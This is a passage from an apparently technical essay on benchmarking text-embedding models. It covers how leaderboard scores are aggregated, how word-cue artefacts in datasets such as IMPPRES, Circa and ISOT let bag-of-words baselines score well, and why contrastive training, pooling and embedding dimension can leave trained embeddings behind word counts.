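The most informative remedy is to report the gain on every task. But for the pilot study that means 364 numbers, and people who consult a leaderboard usually want a ranking. Several shorter summaries keep some of the information the mean discards.

Counting the tasks on which a model scores below the baseline shows how widespread the losses are but not how large, so a loss of a tenth of a point on one task counts the same as a loss of 0.204 on Touché-2020.

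The worst-task gain, a model's lowest gain on any task, gives the size of the largest loss instead. It suits someone who can't tolerate failure on any task. But it depends on a single score, which may be noisy, and adding tasks to a benchmark can lower it but never raise it.

Rescaling addresses the fact that a point is harder to gain on some tasks than on others. It expresses each gain as a share of the distance between a floor and a ceiling:

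rescaled gain = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Gains over the word-count baseline can also be expressed as a percentage of the points between the baseline and a perfect score. OpenAI-Large's gain of 18.4 points on Task 1 then becomes 98%, because only 18.8 points were available. Its 43-point gain on Task 6 becomes 49%, so the baseline's very low score on that task matters less. Its loss of 2.9 points on Task 10 becomes −21%, which is much easier to notice. However, this method makes small differences look large when the baseline is close to 100%.

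The ceiling is also hard to choose, even when it is based on human scores. When El Assadi and colleagues had people do embedding tasks, the annotators scored 97.6 at grouping texts about cities but only 49.2 at grouping scientific papers. On the papers, the two annotators' groupings agreed no more than chance would predict. A ceiling of 49.2 would reflect the task's unclear categories more than what is achievable, and many models would score above 100%. El Assadi and colleagues advise against treating human performance as an upper bound.

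Borda counts, which Enevoldsen and colleagues use for the multilingual MTEB, avoid the problem of scale. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) had earlier proposed eight such rules from voting theory, because averaging assumes that the metrics are comparable. With Borda counts, no single task can dominate the result, however badly the baseline does on it. But they don't show how large a loss is. They also don't show whether a bag-of-words baseline would have beaten any of the models unless it is ranked alongside them.

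### One table, three winners

The next table shows these summaries for the four models with the highest averages in the pilot study, using all 26 tasks. The rescaled gains use the word-count score as the floor and 100% as the ceiling. For the Borda count, the models get 3, 2, 1 and 0 points on each task, from best to worst, and tied models share the points.

| Summary | GTE-Qwen | OpenAI-Large | E5-Mistral | Linq-Mistral |
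|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over the 7 datasets | **75.2** | 75.0 | 74.9 | 73.5 |
| Mean over the 26 tasks | 75.9 | 76.9 | **77.0** | 76.8 |
| Tasks below word counts | **0** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Worst-task gain | **1.6** | −2.9 | −1.0 | −2.2 |
| Mean rescaled gain | 32.8% | **34.6%** | 32.9% | 32.5% |
| Borda points | 34.5 | **49** | 38 | 34.5 |

GTE-Qwen ranks first of the four models when every dataset has equal weight, but last when every task does. The ten implicature tasks, where it trails the other three models, make up one seventh of the average over datasets but 10/26 of the average over tasks. Subtracting the baseline wouldn't change either ranking, because it lowers every model's mean by the same amount.

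OpenAI-Large clearly wins on Borda points and beats each of the other three models on more than half of the tasks, but it also has the worst single result of the four. A ranking rule that is less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean can therefore still put a model that loses on a task in first place, here ahead of the only model that loses on none.

The averages of the top three models differ by only a few tenths of a point, too little to say that one is better. The choice of summary rule also matters most when averages are this close. A model that leads on every task comes first under all of these rules.

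### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

Another weakness of Borda counts is that a model's rank can depend on which other models are included. GTE-Qwen and Linq-Mistral are tied in the table. If word counts are added as a fifth candidate, GTE-Qwen beats them on all 26 tasks and Linq-Mistral beats them on 24. GTE-Qwen then leads 60.5 to 58.5, though neither model's task scores have changed.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found this to be common on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They ranked language models within each subject by accuracy, speed and brevity, treating each measure as a voter. In world history, adding an old Llama-2 model to a table of 15 models moved Claude-3-Opus from above GPT-3.5 to below it. Llama-2 was the least accurate, but it was faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude-3-Opus but not GPT-3.5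 in the speed ranking. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

Comparing models two at a time and picking the one that wins on most criteria avoids this problem but can produce a cycle. In formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity, so no ranking can match all three results. Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that every voting rule for three or more candidates has some flaw of this kind if voters may rank them in any order.

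The flaws matter less when the voters largely agree, and Gordienko and colleagues identify patterns of partial agreement under which majority rankings are always consistent. They also discuss a 2024 result by Zhang and Hardt, who describe a trade-off between diversity and stability in benchmarks with many tasks. If all tasks rank the models alike, the overall ranking is stable, but additional tasks add little information. Tasks that measure different things disagree more often, so the overall ranking depends more on how one combines them.

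The way scores are combined affects some rankings much more than others. *FinTrace* (2026) ranks 13 language models on financial tasks by the mean of nine metrics. Leaving out any one metric, or replacing the mean with the median, changed the order of at most one of the 78 pairs of models. *BenchScope* (2026) reports much less stability for a leaderboard that combines six benchmarks. It drew the benchmark weights at random 10,000 times. The top model changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. Even with weights close to equal, the top model changed in 12% of the draws.

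The choice of benchmarks mattered more than the weights. *BenchScope* compares rankings by Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. The best selection of four benchmarks had a tau of 0.943 with the full ranking, so about 3% of pairs changed order. The worst selection had a tau of 0.764, so about 12% of pairs changed order.

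How stable the rankings of embedding models are depends on the type of task. Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026), in *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks*, re-ranked the models on the multilingual MTEB leaderboard using 15 methods and different selections of datasets. For classification, the new rankings correlated with the official one at 0.93 to 0.97. For retrieval, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.92, and for English clustering, from 0.45 to 0.72. Only one model, llama-embed-nemotron-8b, was among the most consistent across task types in all five languages examined.

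Part of the instability comes from datasets that produce similar rankings. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues treat five of the nine English clustering datasets as one group for this reason, yet a plain mean counts all five separately. In *MTEB-BR* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese benchmark with 22 tasks and 93 models, one retrieval task and one reranking task rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97. The rankings from the clustering tasks differ most from those of the other tasks.

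Enevoldsen and colleagues reduced this kind of repetition in their benchmarks by removing tasks whose scores they could predict from scores on other tasks. That approach favours diversity and tends to keep unusual tasks. Someone who wanted the most stable ranking would have a reason to do the opposite and drop a dataset like Touché-2020, where BM25 ranks first of 33 systems but only about 25th by BEIR average. Dropping it would also remove the largest loss to a word-counting method from the benchmark.

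## How word cues produce high scores

A probe that sees only word counts scores 86.0% on PUB's Task 10 and 81.2% on its Task 1, although both tasks concern what speakers leave unsaid. The most likely explanation is how people made the items. A writer who follows an instruction, or a program that fills in a template, tends to use different words in items with different labels. The probe can then use those words to predict the label.

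### Cues in inference datasets

Researchers call such traces annotation artefacts. They became widely known in 2018 through SNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference. Crowd workers read the caption of a photo and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A system gets the caption (the premise) and one of these sentences (the hypothesis) and must classify the hypothesis as following from the premise, contradicting it or doing neither.

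Two groups, one led by Suchin Gururangan and the other by Adam Poliak, trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone. Judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise requires seeing the premise, yet these classifiers did far better than guessing. Many workers had used a negation to write their false sentence, so words like "nobody" and "no" helped the classifiers identify contradictions. This kind of test, called a partial-input baseline, gives a system only part of each item to see whether that part reveals the answer.

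In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao found a similar cue in a test of argument comprehension, in which a system picks which of two assumptions connects a reason to a claim. BERT scored nearly as well as untrained people, but the word "not" appeared more often in the right options than in the wrong ones. Niven and Kao added a mirrored copy of each item, with the claim negated and the right answer switched, so that "not" appeared equally often in right and wrong options. BERT's accuracy then fell to about chance.

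### Task 10: "some" and "not"

Sravanthi and colleagues took the 2,100 items of Task 10 from IMPPRES, a set of about 25,500 sentence pairs. Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues generated these pairs from templates for *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (2020). Each template fixes the order of the parts of a sentence, and a program fills them in from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. This gives tight control over the wording but produces some odd sentences, such as "Sabrina only reveals this pasta".

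The implicature part of IMPPRES uses pairs of words that differ in strength, such as "some" and "all", "or" and "and", or "good" and "excellent". Linguists call such a pair a scale. A speaker who picks the weaker word suggests that the stronger one doesn't apply. For "some" and "all" there are four sentences:

- Some skateboards tipped over.
- All skateboards tipped over.
- Not all skateboards tipped over.
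- No skateboards tipped over.

Pairing each sentence with each of the other three, in both orders, gives twelve items. The program repeats this 100 times for every scale, with different skateboards and events.

Each item has two labels. The logical label depends only on what the sentences literally state, so "some" leaves open whether "all" is true. The pragmatic label also includes what a speaker would imply, so "some" entails "not all". The table shows the twelve items in short form, with "none" for the fourth sentence. The last three columns give the counts of "some" and "not" in the pair, and z = (count of "some") + (count of "not") − 1.5.

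| Premise | Hypothesis | Logical label | Pragmatic label | "some" | "not" | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| some | not all | neutral | **entailment** | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| not all | some | neutral | **entailment** | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| some | all | neutral | contradiction | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| all | some | entailment | contradiction | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| not all | none | neutral | contradiction | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
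| none | not all | entailment | contradiction | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| all | none | contradiction | contradiction | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| none | all | contradiction | contradiction | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| some | none | contradiction | contradiction | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| none | some | contradiction | contradiction | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| all | not all | contradiction | contradiction | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| not all | all | contradiction | contradiction | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

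The z column can be derived from the labels, though neither Jeretič and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues published it. Deriving it requires assuming that the probe receives both sentences as one text and that the pragmatic labels count as correct.

Under these assumptions, a bag of tokens separates the items perfectly. The label is "entailment" exactly when both "some" and "not" occur, as they do in the two rows where z is positive. In the logistic regression, these two words each have a weight of 1, every other word has a weight of 0, and b = −1.5. A z of 0.5 gives "entailment" a probability of only 62%, but making the weights and b ten times as large would raise it to over 99% without changing any answer. The bag doesn't record which sentence came first, but the order doesn't matter because reversing a pair never changes its pragmatic label.

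The same happens with "or" and "and", where the cue words are "or" and "both". Each row below covers a pair in both orders.

| Sentences in the pair | Pragmatic label | "or" | "both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| These cats or those fish appear. / These cats and those fish don't both appear. | **entailment** | 1 | 1 |
| These cats or those fish appear. / These cats and those fish appear. | contradiction | 1 | 0 |
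| These cats and those fish don't both appear. / Neither these cats nor those fish appear. | contradiction | 0 | 1 |
| These cats and those fish appear. / Neither these cats nor those fish appear. | contradiction | 0 | 0 |
| These cats or those fish appear. / Neither these cats nor those fish appear. | contradiction | 1 | 0 |
| These cats and those fish appear. / These cats and those fish don't both appear. | contradiction | 0 | 1 |

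Again, the sum of the two counts exceeds 1.5 only for entailments. ("Nor" is a separate word from "or".) A single probe could combine the two rules by giving all four words a weight of 1. But the rules would make some mistakes, because the templates also put "some" where it is unrelated to the label, as in "Those girls or senators fixed some skateboards".

Other scales don't have such a cue. "Banks are fine" pragmatically entails "Banks are not great". The other two sentences, "Banks are great" and "Banks are not fine", contradict each other, but together they contain the same words as the entailment pair. A bag-of-tokens model therefore can't tell the two pairs apart, whatever its weights. It does best on this scale by always answering "contradiction", which is right for ten of the twelve items and gives the majority floor of 83.3%. Number words have the same problem: "Ten bananas were scorching"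 and "One hundred bananas weren't scorching" contain the same words as the pair with "ten" and "one hundred" swapped.

If the word cue explains the result on Task 10, the baseline should do very well on "some" and "all" and no better than the majority floor on adjectives and numbers. This would be easy to check with separate scores, but Sun and colleagues report only one score for the whole task.

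Sravanthi and colleagues also give the number of items in PUB but not which items they selected or how they labelled them. With all twelve pairs and pragmatic labels, two of the twelve items are entailments, so the chance floor is (2/12)² + (10/12)² = 72.2%. With logical labels, there are two entailments, four neutral items and six contradictions, so the chance floor is 38.9%. The random baseline scored 62.9%, which matches neither, so PUB probably uses a selection of the pairs or merges some labels.

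The word-count score is also evidence against logical labels on the full set. With those labels, "some" followed by "all" is neutral, but "all" followed by "some" is an entailment, and a bag of tokens can't distinguish the two. "Not all" and "none" cause the same problem. A bag of tokens can therefore get at most ten of the twelve right, or 83.3%, but the baseline scored 86.0%. Pragmatic labels are more likely, though not certain.

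They might also explain why people's answers agreed only moderately with the official labels on this task. Under the pragmatic scheme, "All skateboards tipped over" contradicts "Some skateboards tipped over", but many people would say the second sentence follows from the first.

Jeretič and colleagues warn that their dataset, IMPPRES, "contains simple regularities that supervised classifiers may learn to exploit". They intended it only for testing models that had learned inference from ordinary datasets, so training a probe on IMPPRES items is the use they warned against.

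The IMPPRES paper tested three models trained on MultiNLI, a general inference dataset. A bag-of-words model that summed the GloVe vectors of each sentence was erratic even on the control items, six plain contradictions such as "all" and "none", while BERT got practically all of them right. This suggests that the 86.0% on Task 10 reflects what a word-counting method can learn from the templates, and that it could use little of this skill elsewhere. The comparison isn't exact, since Sun and colleagues used raw counts and different training data.

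BERT's answers were also mixed on the implicature items for "some" and "all": 55% fitted the pragmatic labels, 36% fitted the logical ones and the rest fitted neither. It treated "good" and "excellent" as synonyms. Embeddings may similarly fail to distinguish clearly between small words such as "some" and "all", which would help explain why nine of the fourteen models do worse than word counts here.

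However, a word cue isn't always an accident of the templates. Presuppositions survive negation as well as questions, so "Jo's cat didn't yawn" still presupposes that Jo has a cat. The bag-of-words model recognised surviving presuppositions at least 90% of the time in cases where it had passed two related checks. Jeretič and colleagues suggest this is possible because a word that triggers a presupposition usually does so wherever it stands in the sentence. If so, a model that uses the words but ignores their order comes close to following the actual rule of English.

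### Task 1: answers without "yes" or "no"

Task 1, on telling direct answers from indirect ones, uses the Circa dataset. Louis, Roth and Radlinski (2020), in *I'd rather just go to bed*, had crowd workers write yes-or-no questions for ten everyday situations, such as asking a friend about food or meeting a new neighbour. Other workers were instructed to answer without "yes", "no" or similar words like "yeah", but clearly enough for a friend to infer the meaning. The dataset contains 34,268 pairs of a question and an indirect answer.

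Half of the items in Task 1 have direct answers, and Circa wasn't designed to contain any. Sravanthi and colleagues say they drew the items from Circa but don't say where the direct answers came from. If they wrote new answers, or put "yes" or "no" in front of existing ones, a single word would often reveal the label. Such words would be common in the direct answers but missing from the indirect ones, which crowd workers were told to write without them.

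This explanation is hard to reconcile with the baseline's score of only 81.2%. If a word occurred in every direct answer and in no indirect one, the baseline should have scored close to 100%, the score GTE-Qwen achieved. At least three things could explain the gap.

Direct answers may use many different words. Suppose a share s of them contains a cue word that the probe has learned, and the probe calls everything else indirect. With equal numbers of both labels, and no cue words in the indirect answers, its accuracy is:

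accuracy = 0.5 + 0.5 · s

An accuracy of 81.2% then corresponds to s = 62.4%. The other direct answers might say "sure", "of course" or "I do".

The probe may also have had too few training examples. If Sun and colleagues kept to MTEB's usual 8 to 16 training texts per label, a word that occurs in 3% of direct answers would be missing from all 16 direct examples about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61), and the probe couldn't then use it. This should affect embeddings less, since "sure" and "yes" probably change them in similar ways. That would explain most models' near-perfect scores even if none of them infer what a speaker implies.

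Alternatively, Sravanthi and colleagues may have added no words and instead sorted existing Circa answers by how plainly they state their meaning. "I would love to", which workers gave 59 times as a "yes", is arguably direct. In that case, no single word would mark the label, and 81.2% would be a rather good score for a method that counts words. We would have to check the items to know which explanation is right.

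Directness may also be defined by the words an answer contains. When Louis and colleagues searched film dialogues for answers to yes-or-no questions, they counted an answer as direct if it contained "yes", "no", "maybe" or a related term such as "okay" or "yup". About 53% of 6,327 answers did. If PUB uses the same definition, looking for these words is the correct way to do the task rather than a shortcut, but then a perfect score wouldn't show whether a model understands implicature.

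Interpreting an indirect answer seems more demanding, and this is what Louis and colleagues wanted models to do. Five people judged how the person asking would understand each answer. In the simpler version of the task, the labels are "yes", "no", "yes, under some conditions" and "in the middle". Louis and colleagues trained BERT on the question alone, the answer alone and both together:

| Input | Accuracy |
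|---|---|
| None (always "yes") | 49.3% |
| Question only | 56.0% |
| Answer only | 81.7% |
| Question and answer | 87.8% |

Given only the answer, BERT still gets 32.4 of the 38.5 points (84%) that it gains over the majority-class baseline when given both the question and the answer. The question helps mostly when the same answer could mean different things. For example, "I have plenty of energy" means "no" in reply to "Do you need a nap?", but the answer-only model labeled it "yes".

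On SNLI, a result like this would be damning, because whether a hypothesis follows depends on the premise. Louis and colleagues reasonably argue that their case is different, since their task is about what answers mean, and "I would like that" means "yes" after almost any question. The cues also work in new situations. When Louis and colleagues trained the answer-only model on nine of the ten situations and tested it on the tenth, it still averaged 80.1%. The test isn't very hard, because the workers and instructions were the same in all ten, but it suggests that the model learned something about English answers that applies beyond a few topics.

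### A fake-news corpus that needs no articles

Cues can also fail completely outside the dataset in which a model learned them. Published accuracies on ISOT, a popular corpus for training fake-news detectors, often exceed 99%. Its 21,417 real articles all come from the news agency Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, so no publisher supplied both kinds. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, investigated what the high scores depend on and found three leaks, meaning features that reveal the label without the need to judge whether a story is true.

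The most obvious cue is the subject field that accompanies each article. Real articles have the subject "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and fake ones have one of six others, such as "left-news" or "Middle-east". A classifier given only this field reached an F1 of 1.000, which means it made no mistakes.

The name "(Reuters)" is another leak. It appears in 99.2% of the real articles, usually in the opening line, and in 0.04% of the fake ones. Thousands of articles also occur more than once. With an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test articles appear word for word in the training set, so a model can label them correctly by memorizing them.

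Verma then removed the leaks and trained logistic regression on what was left. The classifier used counts of single words and two-word sequences, weighted by rarity.

| Input | Test F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.000 |
| Title and text, with Reuters tags and duplicates | 0.994 |
| Duplicates removed | 0.987 |
| Reuters tags removed | 0.989 |
| Both removed | 0.981 |
| Both removed, titles only | 0.927 |
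| Both removed, trained on 543 articles | 0.933 |
| Both removed, 100 strongest words deleted | 0.960 |
| Both removed, 1,000 strongest words deleted | 0.926 |

Cleaning the text barely affects the score because the remaining cues are spread over the whole style of the articles. Reuters reporters write "said" and name the day of the week, while the fake articles contain web-page phrases such as "featured image" and "getty images". Deleting the thousand most useful words still leaves an F1 of 0.926, because many weaker ones also help separate real articles from fake ones. ISOT differs in this way from the "some" and "all" items, where removing two words would destroy the cue. Deleting a few telltale words from a dataset may therefore achieve very little.

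To find out whether the style cues work elsewhere, Verma trained models on real articles about US politics and tested them on ones about world news. The fake articles in the two sets also came from different subject categories. Another test used the newest articles. Verma compared the best of four linear classifiers that used word counts with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained on the same articles.

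About 12% of the articles in these two tests are fake, compared with 46% in the random split. F1 tends to drop when fake articles are rarer, because false alarms then make up a larger share of all alarms. The last two columns correct for this by restoring the original proportion.

| Test articles | Word counts, F1 | DistilBERT, F1 | Word counts, corrected | DistilBERT, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
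| Random split | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Newest articles | 0.977 | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Other subjects | 0.807 | 0.259 | 0.943 | 0.689 |

DistilBERT does slightly better than the word-count model on the random split but much worse on other subjects, where it labels almost everything as fake. A badly placed threshold explains part of this failure, but DistilBERT also ranks the articles less well. Its average precision, which doesn't depend on a threshold, falls from 1.000 to 0.871, while the word-count model's falls from nearly 1.000 to 0.948. Verma repeated the training with five random seeds, and DistilBERT's average precision was lower than the word-count model's every time. Someone choosing between the two by their scores on the random split would pick the model that does worse on new subjects.

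Nothing in the training data would have revealed the problem. The same DistilBERT model had an F1 of 0.9995 on held-out articles on the training subjects. Testing on newer articles, which people often recommend as a realistic check, doesn't reveal it either, because the publishers' house styles hardly changed over the period.

The hardest test used LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. Verma trained two word-count models and DistilBERT on all of ISOT and applied them to 1,267 of these statements. ROC-AUC measures the probability that a randomly chosen false statement gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing gives 0.5. The three models scored 0.540, 0.562 and 0.569. None was as accurate as a program that calls every statement true, which is right 56.4% of the time.

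This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. A LIAR statement averages 18 words and an ISOT article about 415, so the different kind of text may explain some of the failure, as Verma acknowledges. Many statements also can't be judged true or false from their text alone, so even a model that used no shortcuts might do poorly on LIAR. Still, if the models had learned a general sign of falsehood from ISOT, they would probably have done better.

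A more capable model can't solve the problem, because all of ISOT's true articles come from Reuters and all its false ones come from other outlets. A rule that detects Reuters style would give the same answer on every article as a rule that detects truth, and nothing in training favors the truth rule, which is harder to learn. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem in their logic test by using every formula in both a true and a false pair. For news, Verma suggests collecting true and false articles from the same publisher, such as stories that an outlet later corrected or retracted alongside its accurate ones.

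## Why a trained embedding can lose to word counts

Word cues explain why the bag of tokens scores well on some tasks, but not why trained models score lower. The models process the same words, so their embeddings could carry the same cues. On Task 10, a probe may need little more information than whether "some" and "not" both occur in a text, yet nine of the fourteen embeddings in the pilot study do worse than word counts. The cause could be how developers train the models, how a model merges many word vectors into one, the limited length of the embedding, or the probe.

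### What contrastive training rewards

Most embedding models learn by contrastive training, which raises the cosine similarity within pairs of texts that belong together and lowers it between texts that don't. The usual loss function, which training tries to make as small as possible, is InfoNCE:

loss = −ln( e^(s⁺/τ) / ( e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ) ) )

Here s⁺ is the cosine between a text (the anchor) and its partner (the positive). The sum runs over the cosines s⁻ between the anchor and unrelated texts (the negatives). The temperature τ sets how much small differences between cosines matter, and 0.05 is a typical value.

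A triplet consists of an anchor, a positive and a negative. For the first two we can use a pair from SNLI that Sun and colleagues cite as typical of the shallow examples in training data:

- Anchor: "A boy is jumping on a skateboard"
- Positive: "The boy does a skateboarding trick"
- Negative: "A woman is slicing an onion"

Suppose the cosines are 0.80 for the positive and 0.10 for the negative. The loss is then ln(1 + e^((0.10 − 0.80)/0.05)) = ln(1 + e^−14), which is less than a millionth. Training has almost nothing left to improve on this example, and a model that ignored the word "not" would do just as well.

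If the negative is instead "A boy is not jumping on a skateboard", it shares nearly all its words with the anchor, so their cosine similarity might be 0.95. The loss is then ln(1 + e^3), or about 3.05, and training pushes the two sentences apart. Near-copies like this teach a model that "not" matters, but negatives are often texts from other pairs in the same batch, which rarely differ from the anchor by a single small word.

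Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, explain which words should gain weight under such training. When a model has to find a sentence's partner among random sentences, a word helps to the extent that it predicts the other words in the partner. Its information gain measures this:

KL(w) = Σ P(v | w) · ln( P(v | w) / P(v) )

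The sum runs over all words v. P(v) is the share of v among all words, and P(v | w) is its share among the words in sentences that contain w. Suppose music words make up 2% of all words but 30% of the words in sentences with "guitar". If we sort words into just two groups, music words and all others, the information gain of "guitar" is 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.02) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.98), or about 0.58. The word "not" occurs in sentences on every topic, so its information gain should be close to zero.

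Kurita and colleagues compared nine contrastively trained encoders with the models they were built from. They estimated each word's contribution by fading the word in from a blank placeholder and tracking how the embedding changed. In one version of BERT, information gain explained none of the variation in these contributions before contrastive training and about 30% afterwards. In another version, it explained about a quarter both before and after, but after training the contributions rose twice as steeply with information gain. Nouns such as "guitar" and "horse" gained weight, "is" lost weight, and "a" and "with" hardly changed.

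These results are consistent with the idea that contrastive training makes small words less important, but they aren't a direct test of it. They include no separate figures for "not" or "some" and don't cover models trained for search. Most of the variation also remains unexplained.

BM25 gives common words little weight too. A probe on raw word counts differs from both because "not" has its own column, and the probe can give it whatever weight best fits the labels.

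Training on more examples with negation may not solve the problem, which *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls negation blindness. The paper describes earlier experiments in which BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet still handled negation poorly after further training on pairs that contained it.

The clearest evidence that training can make a model lose to word counts comes from retraining one without changing its design. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) tested search on Greek documents about energy, law and finance, plus a mixed set. BM25 had an average nDCG@10 of 0.757. Qwen3 Embedding scored 0.614, 0.684 and 0.680 with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, so going from 4 to 8 billion didn't help. An Nvidia model with one billion parameters scored 0.362, but retraining it on 65,773 Greek queries and their matching passages raised this to 0.835. Its size,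 embedding length and pooling method presumably stayed the same, so none of them had forced it to score below BM25.

The retrained model's lead over BM25 didn't carry over to general Greek text, where BM25 was better. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who work for the Athens company that released the model, point out that language models wrote the test queries and tended to reuse words from the source passages, which favours BM25. A model trained on little Greek also has a broader problem than one that fails to account for "not". The experiment shows that training can cause an embedding to lose to word counts, but it doesn't show that small words explain the loss on Task 10.

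### Many word vectors, one embedding

A transformer computes a vector for every token, and an embedding model then reduces these to a single vector, a step called pooling. Some models use mean pooling, which averages all the token vectors. Others keep only the vector of one special token at the start or end of the text, and are trained so that this vector summarizes the text.

Averaging token vectors can dilute the effect of a single word. Suppose all token vectors have length 1. If the other vectors stayed the same, adding "not" to a 20-token text would move the average by at most 2/21, or about 0.1, and adding it to a 200-token text would move the average by at most 2/201, or about 0.01. In a bag of tokens, the count for "not" would go from 0 to 1 in both texts.

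But a transformer adjusts every vector to its context, so "not" can change the vector of "jumping" before the vectors are averaged. Dilution therefore depends on whether training rewarded the network for passing that information on.

*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes a related problem it calls "lexical collapse", which results from compressing a text of any length into a fixed-size vector.

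Multi-vector models avoid this step by keeping a vector for every token. To score a document, they find the best-matching document token for each query token and add up these similarities:

score(q, d) = Σ max cos(qᵢ, dⱼ)

The sum is over query tokens i, and the maximum is over document tokens j. As in BM25, each query word is matched separately, but "hound" can now match "dog". If multi-vector models do much better than single-vector ones on the same test, pooling is a plausible reason. The LIMIT search test allows this comparison, although it was designed to study embedding length.

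### LIMIT and the number of dimensions

The dimension of an embedding is how many numbers it contains. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) prove that this number limits which sets of documents a search can return.

Take n documents with vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. A query vector of length 1 retrieves a set of k documents with margin γ if every document in the set scores at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. If some query can do this for each possible set of k documents, then

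C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and therefore d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The proof is short. Queries for two different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around the query vectors don't overlap. All of these balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, whose volume is ((1 + γ)/γ)^d times that of a small ball. There can't be more small balls, and hence more sets, than this ratio allows.

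With a margin of 0.1 and a million documents, retrieving every possible set of ten takes at least 52 dimensions, and retrieving every possible set of 1,000 takes at least 3,296. With ten million documents, the minimum for sets of 1,000 rises to 4,257, more than the 4,096 dimensions of the largest common embeddings. But no real search system needs to return every possible set, so the theorem alone doesn't show that current embeddings are too short.

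The bound also gives only a minimum number of dimensions, which may not be enough. To see how many are enough in the best case, Weller and colleagues left out text and language models. They gave every document and query its own vector and used the correct answers as training data to adjust the vectors directly until each query retrieved its two documents. Then they added documents until the method failed. Four dimensions were enough for all pairs of about 10 documents, 12 for about 47, and 45 for about 626. A curve through these points suggests limits of about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096, but it extrapolates far beyond the data.

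LIMIT turns this exercise into ordinary language. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things a person likes, such as Hawaiian pizza or sports cars, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing. Exactly two documents answer each query, always from the same set of 46, and nearly every pair in that set answers some query. A small version contains only these 46 documents, so two random picks would find 4.3% of the relevant ones on average. The table shows the percentage of relevant documents that each system found in its top two or top 100 results.

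| System | Dimensions | Small version, top 2 | Full version, top 2 | Full version, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | one per word | 97.8 | 85.7 | 93.6 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | one vector per token | 83.5 | 23.1 | 54.8 |
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 54.3 | 3.0 | 18.9 |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 33.7 | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 29.5 | 1.3 | 8.3 |
| E5-Mistral, shortened | 2,048 | 28.9 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
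| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 19.0 | 0.8 | 4.8 |

BM25 does so well on LIMIT because the queries and documents use the same words, not because it has a better grasp of the question. As a control, Weller and colleagues replaced the words for things people like with synonyms in the documents of LIMIT's small version, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3 Embedding's by 38.9%, leaving BM25 below most of the single-vector models.

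The models score higher when they use more of their dimensions, but dimension can't be the main reason they fail on the small version. Twelve dimensions are enough for its 46 documents, and the models have thousands. Weller and colleagues see dimension as a fundamental limit, but they concede that these failures point to other weaknesses. When they trained a model on the test queries themselves, it found 98.4% of the relevant documents in its top ten with only 32 dimensions. A model trained on similar queries about other things people like never found more than 2.8%.

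Later work also suggests that dimension is rarely what limits retrieval. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that a dimension proportional to k · log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient to retrieve every set of k documents from a collection of n with close to the largest possible margin. For sets of ten, going from a million to a billion documents therefore multiplies the required dimension by only about 1.6. They also found that the sigmoid loss function needed far fewer dimensions than InfoNCE to separate relevant from irrelevant documents, so the thresholds that Weller and colleagues measured with InfoNCE are partly due to the training method.

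In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) examined real embeddings on 20 search datasets, including LIMIT. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the correct answers to calculate a good vector for each query. On nearly every dataset, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents. The vectors that models computed from the query text rarely retrieved more than 50%, even after further training.

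The 95% result rules out a lack of dimensions as the problem on these datasets, but it doesn't show that the document vectors represent meaning well. With thousands of adjustable numbers per query and knowledge of the answers, one could probably find good query vectors even if the document vectors were random.

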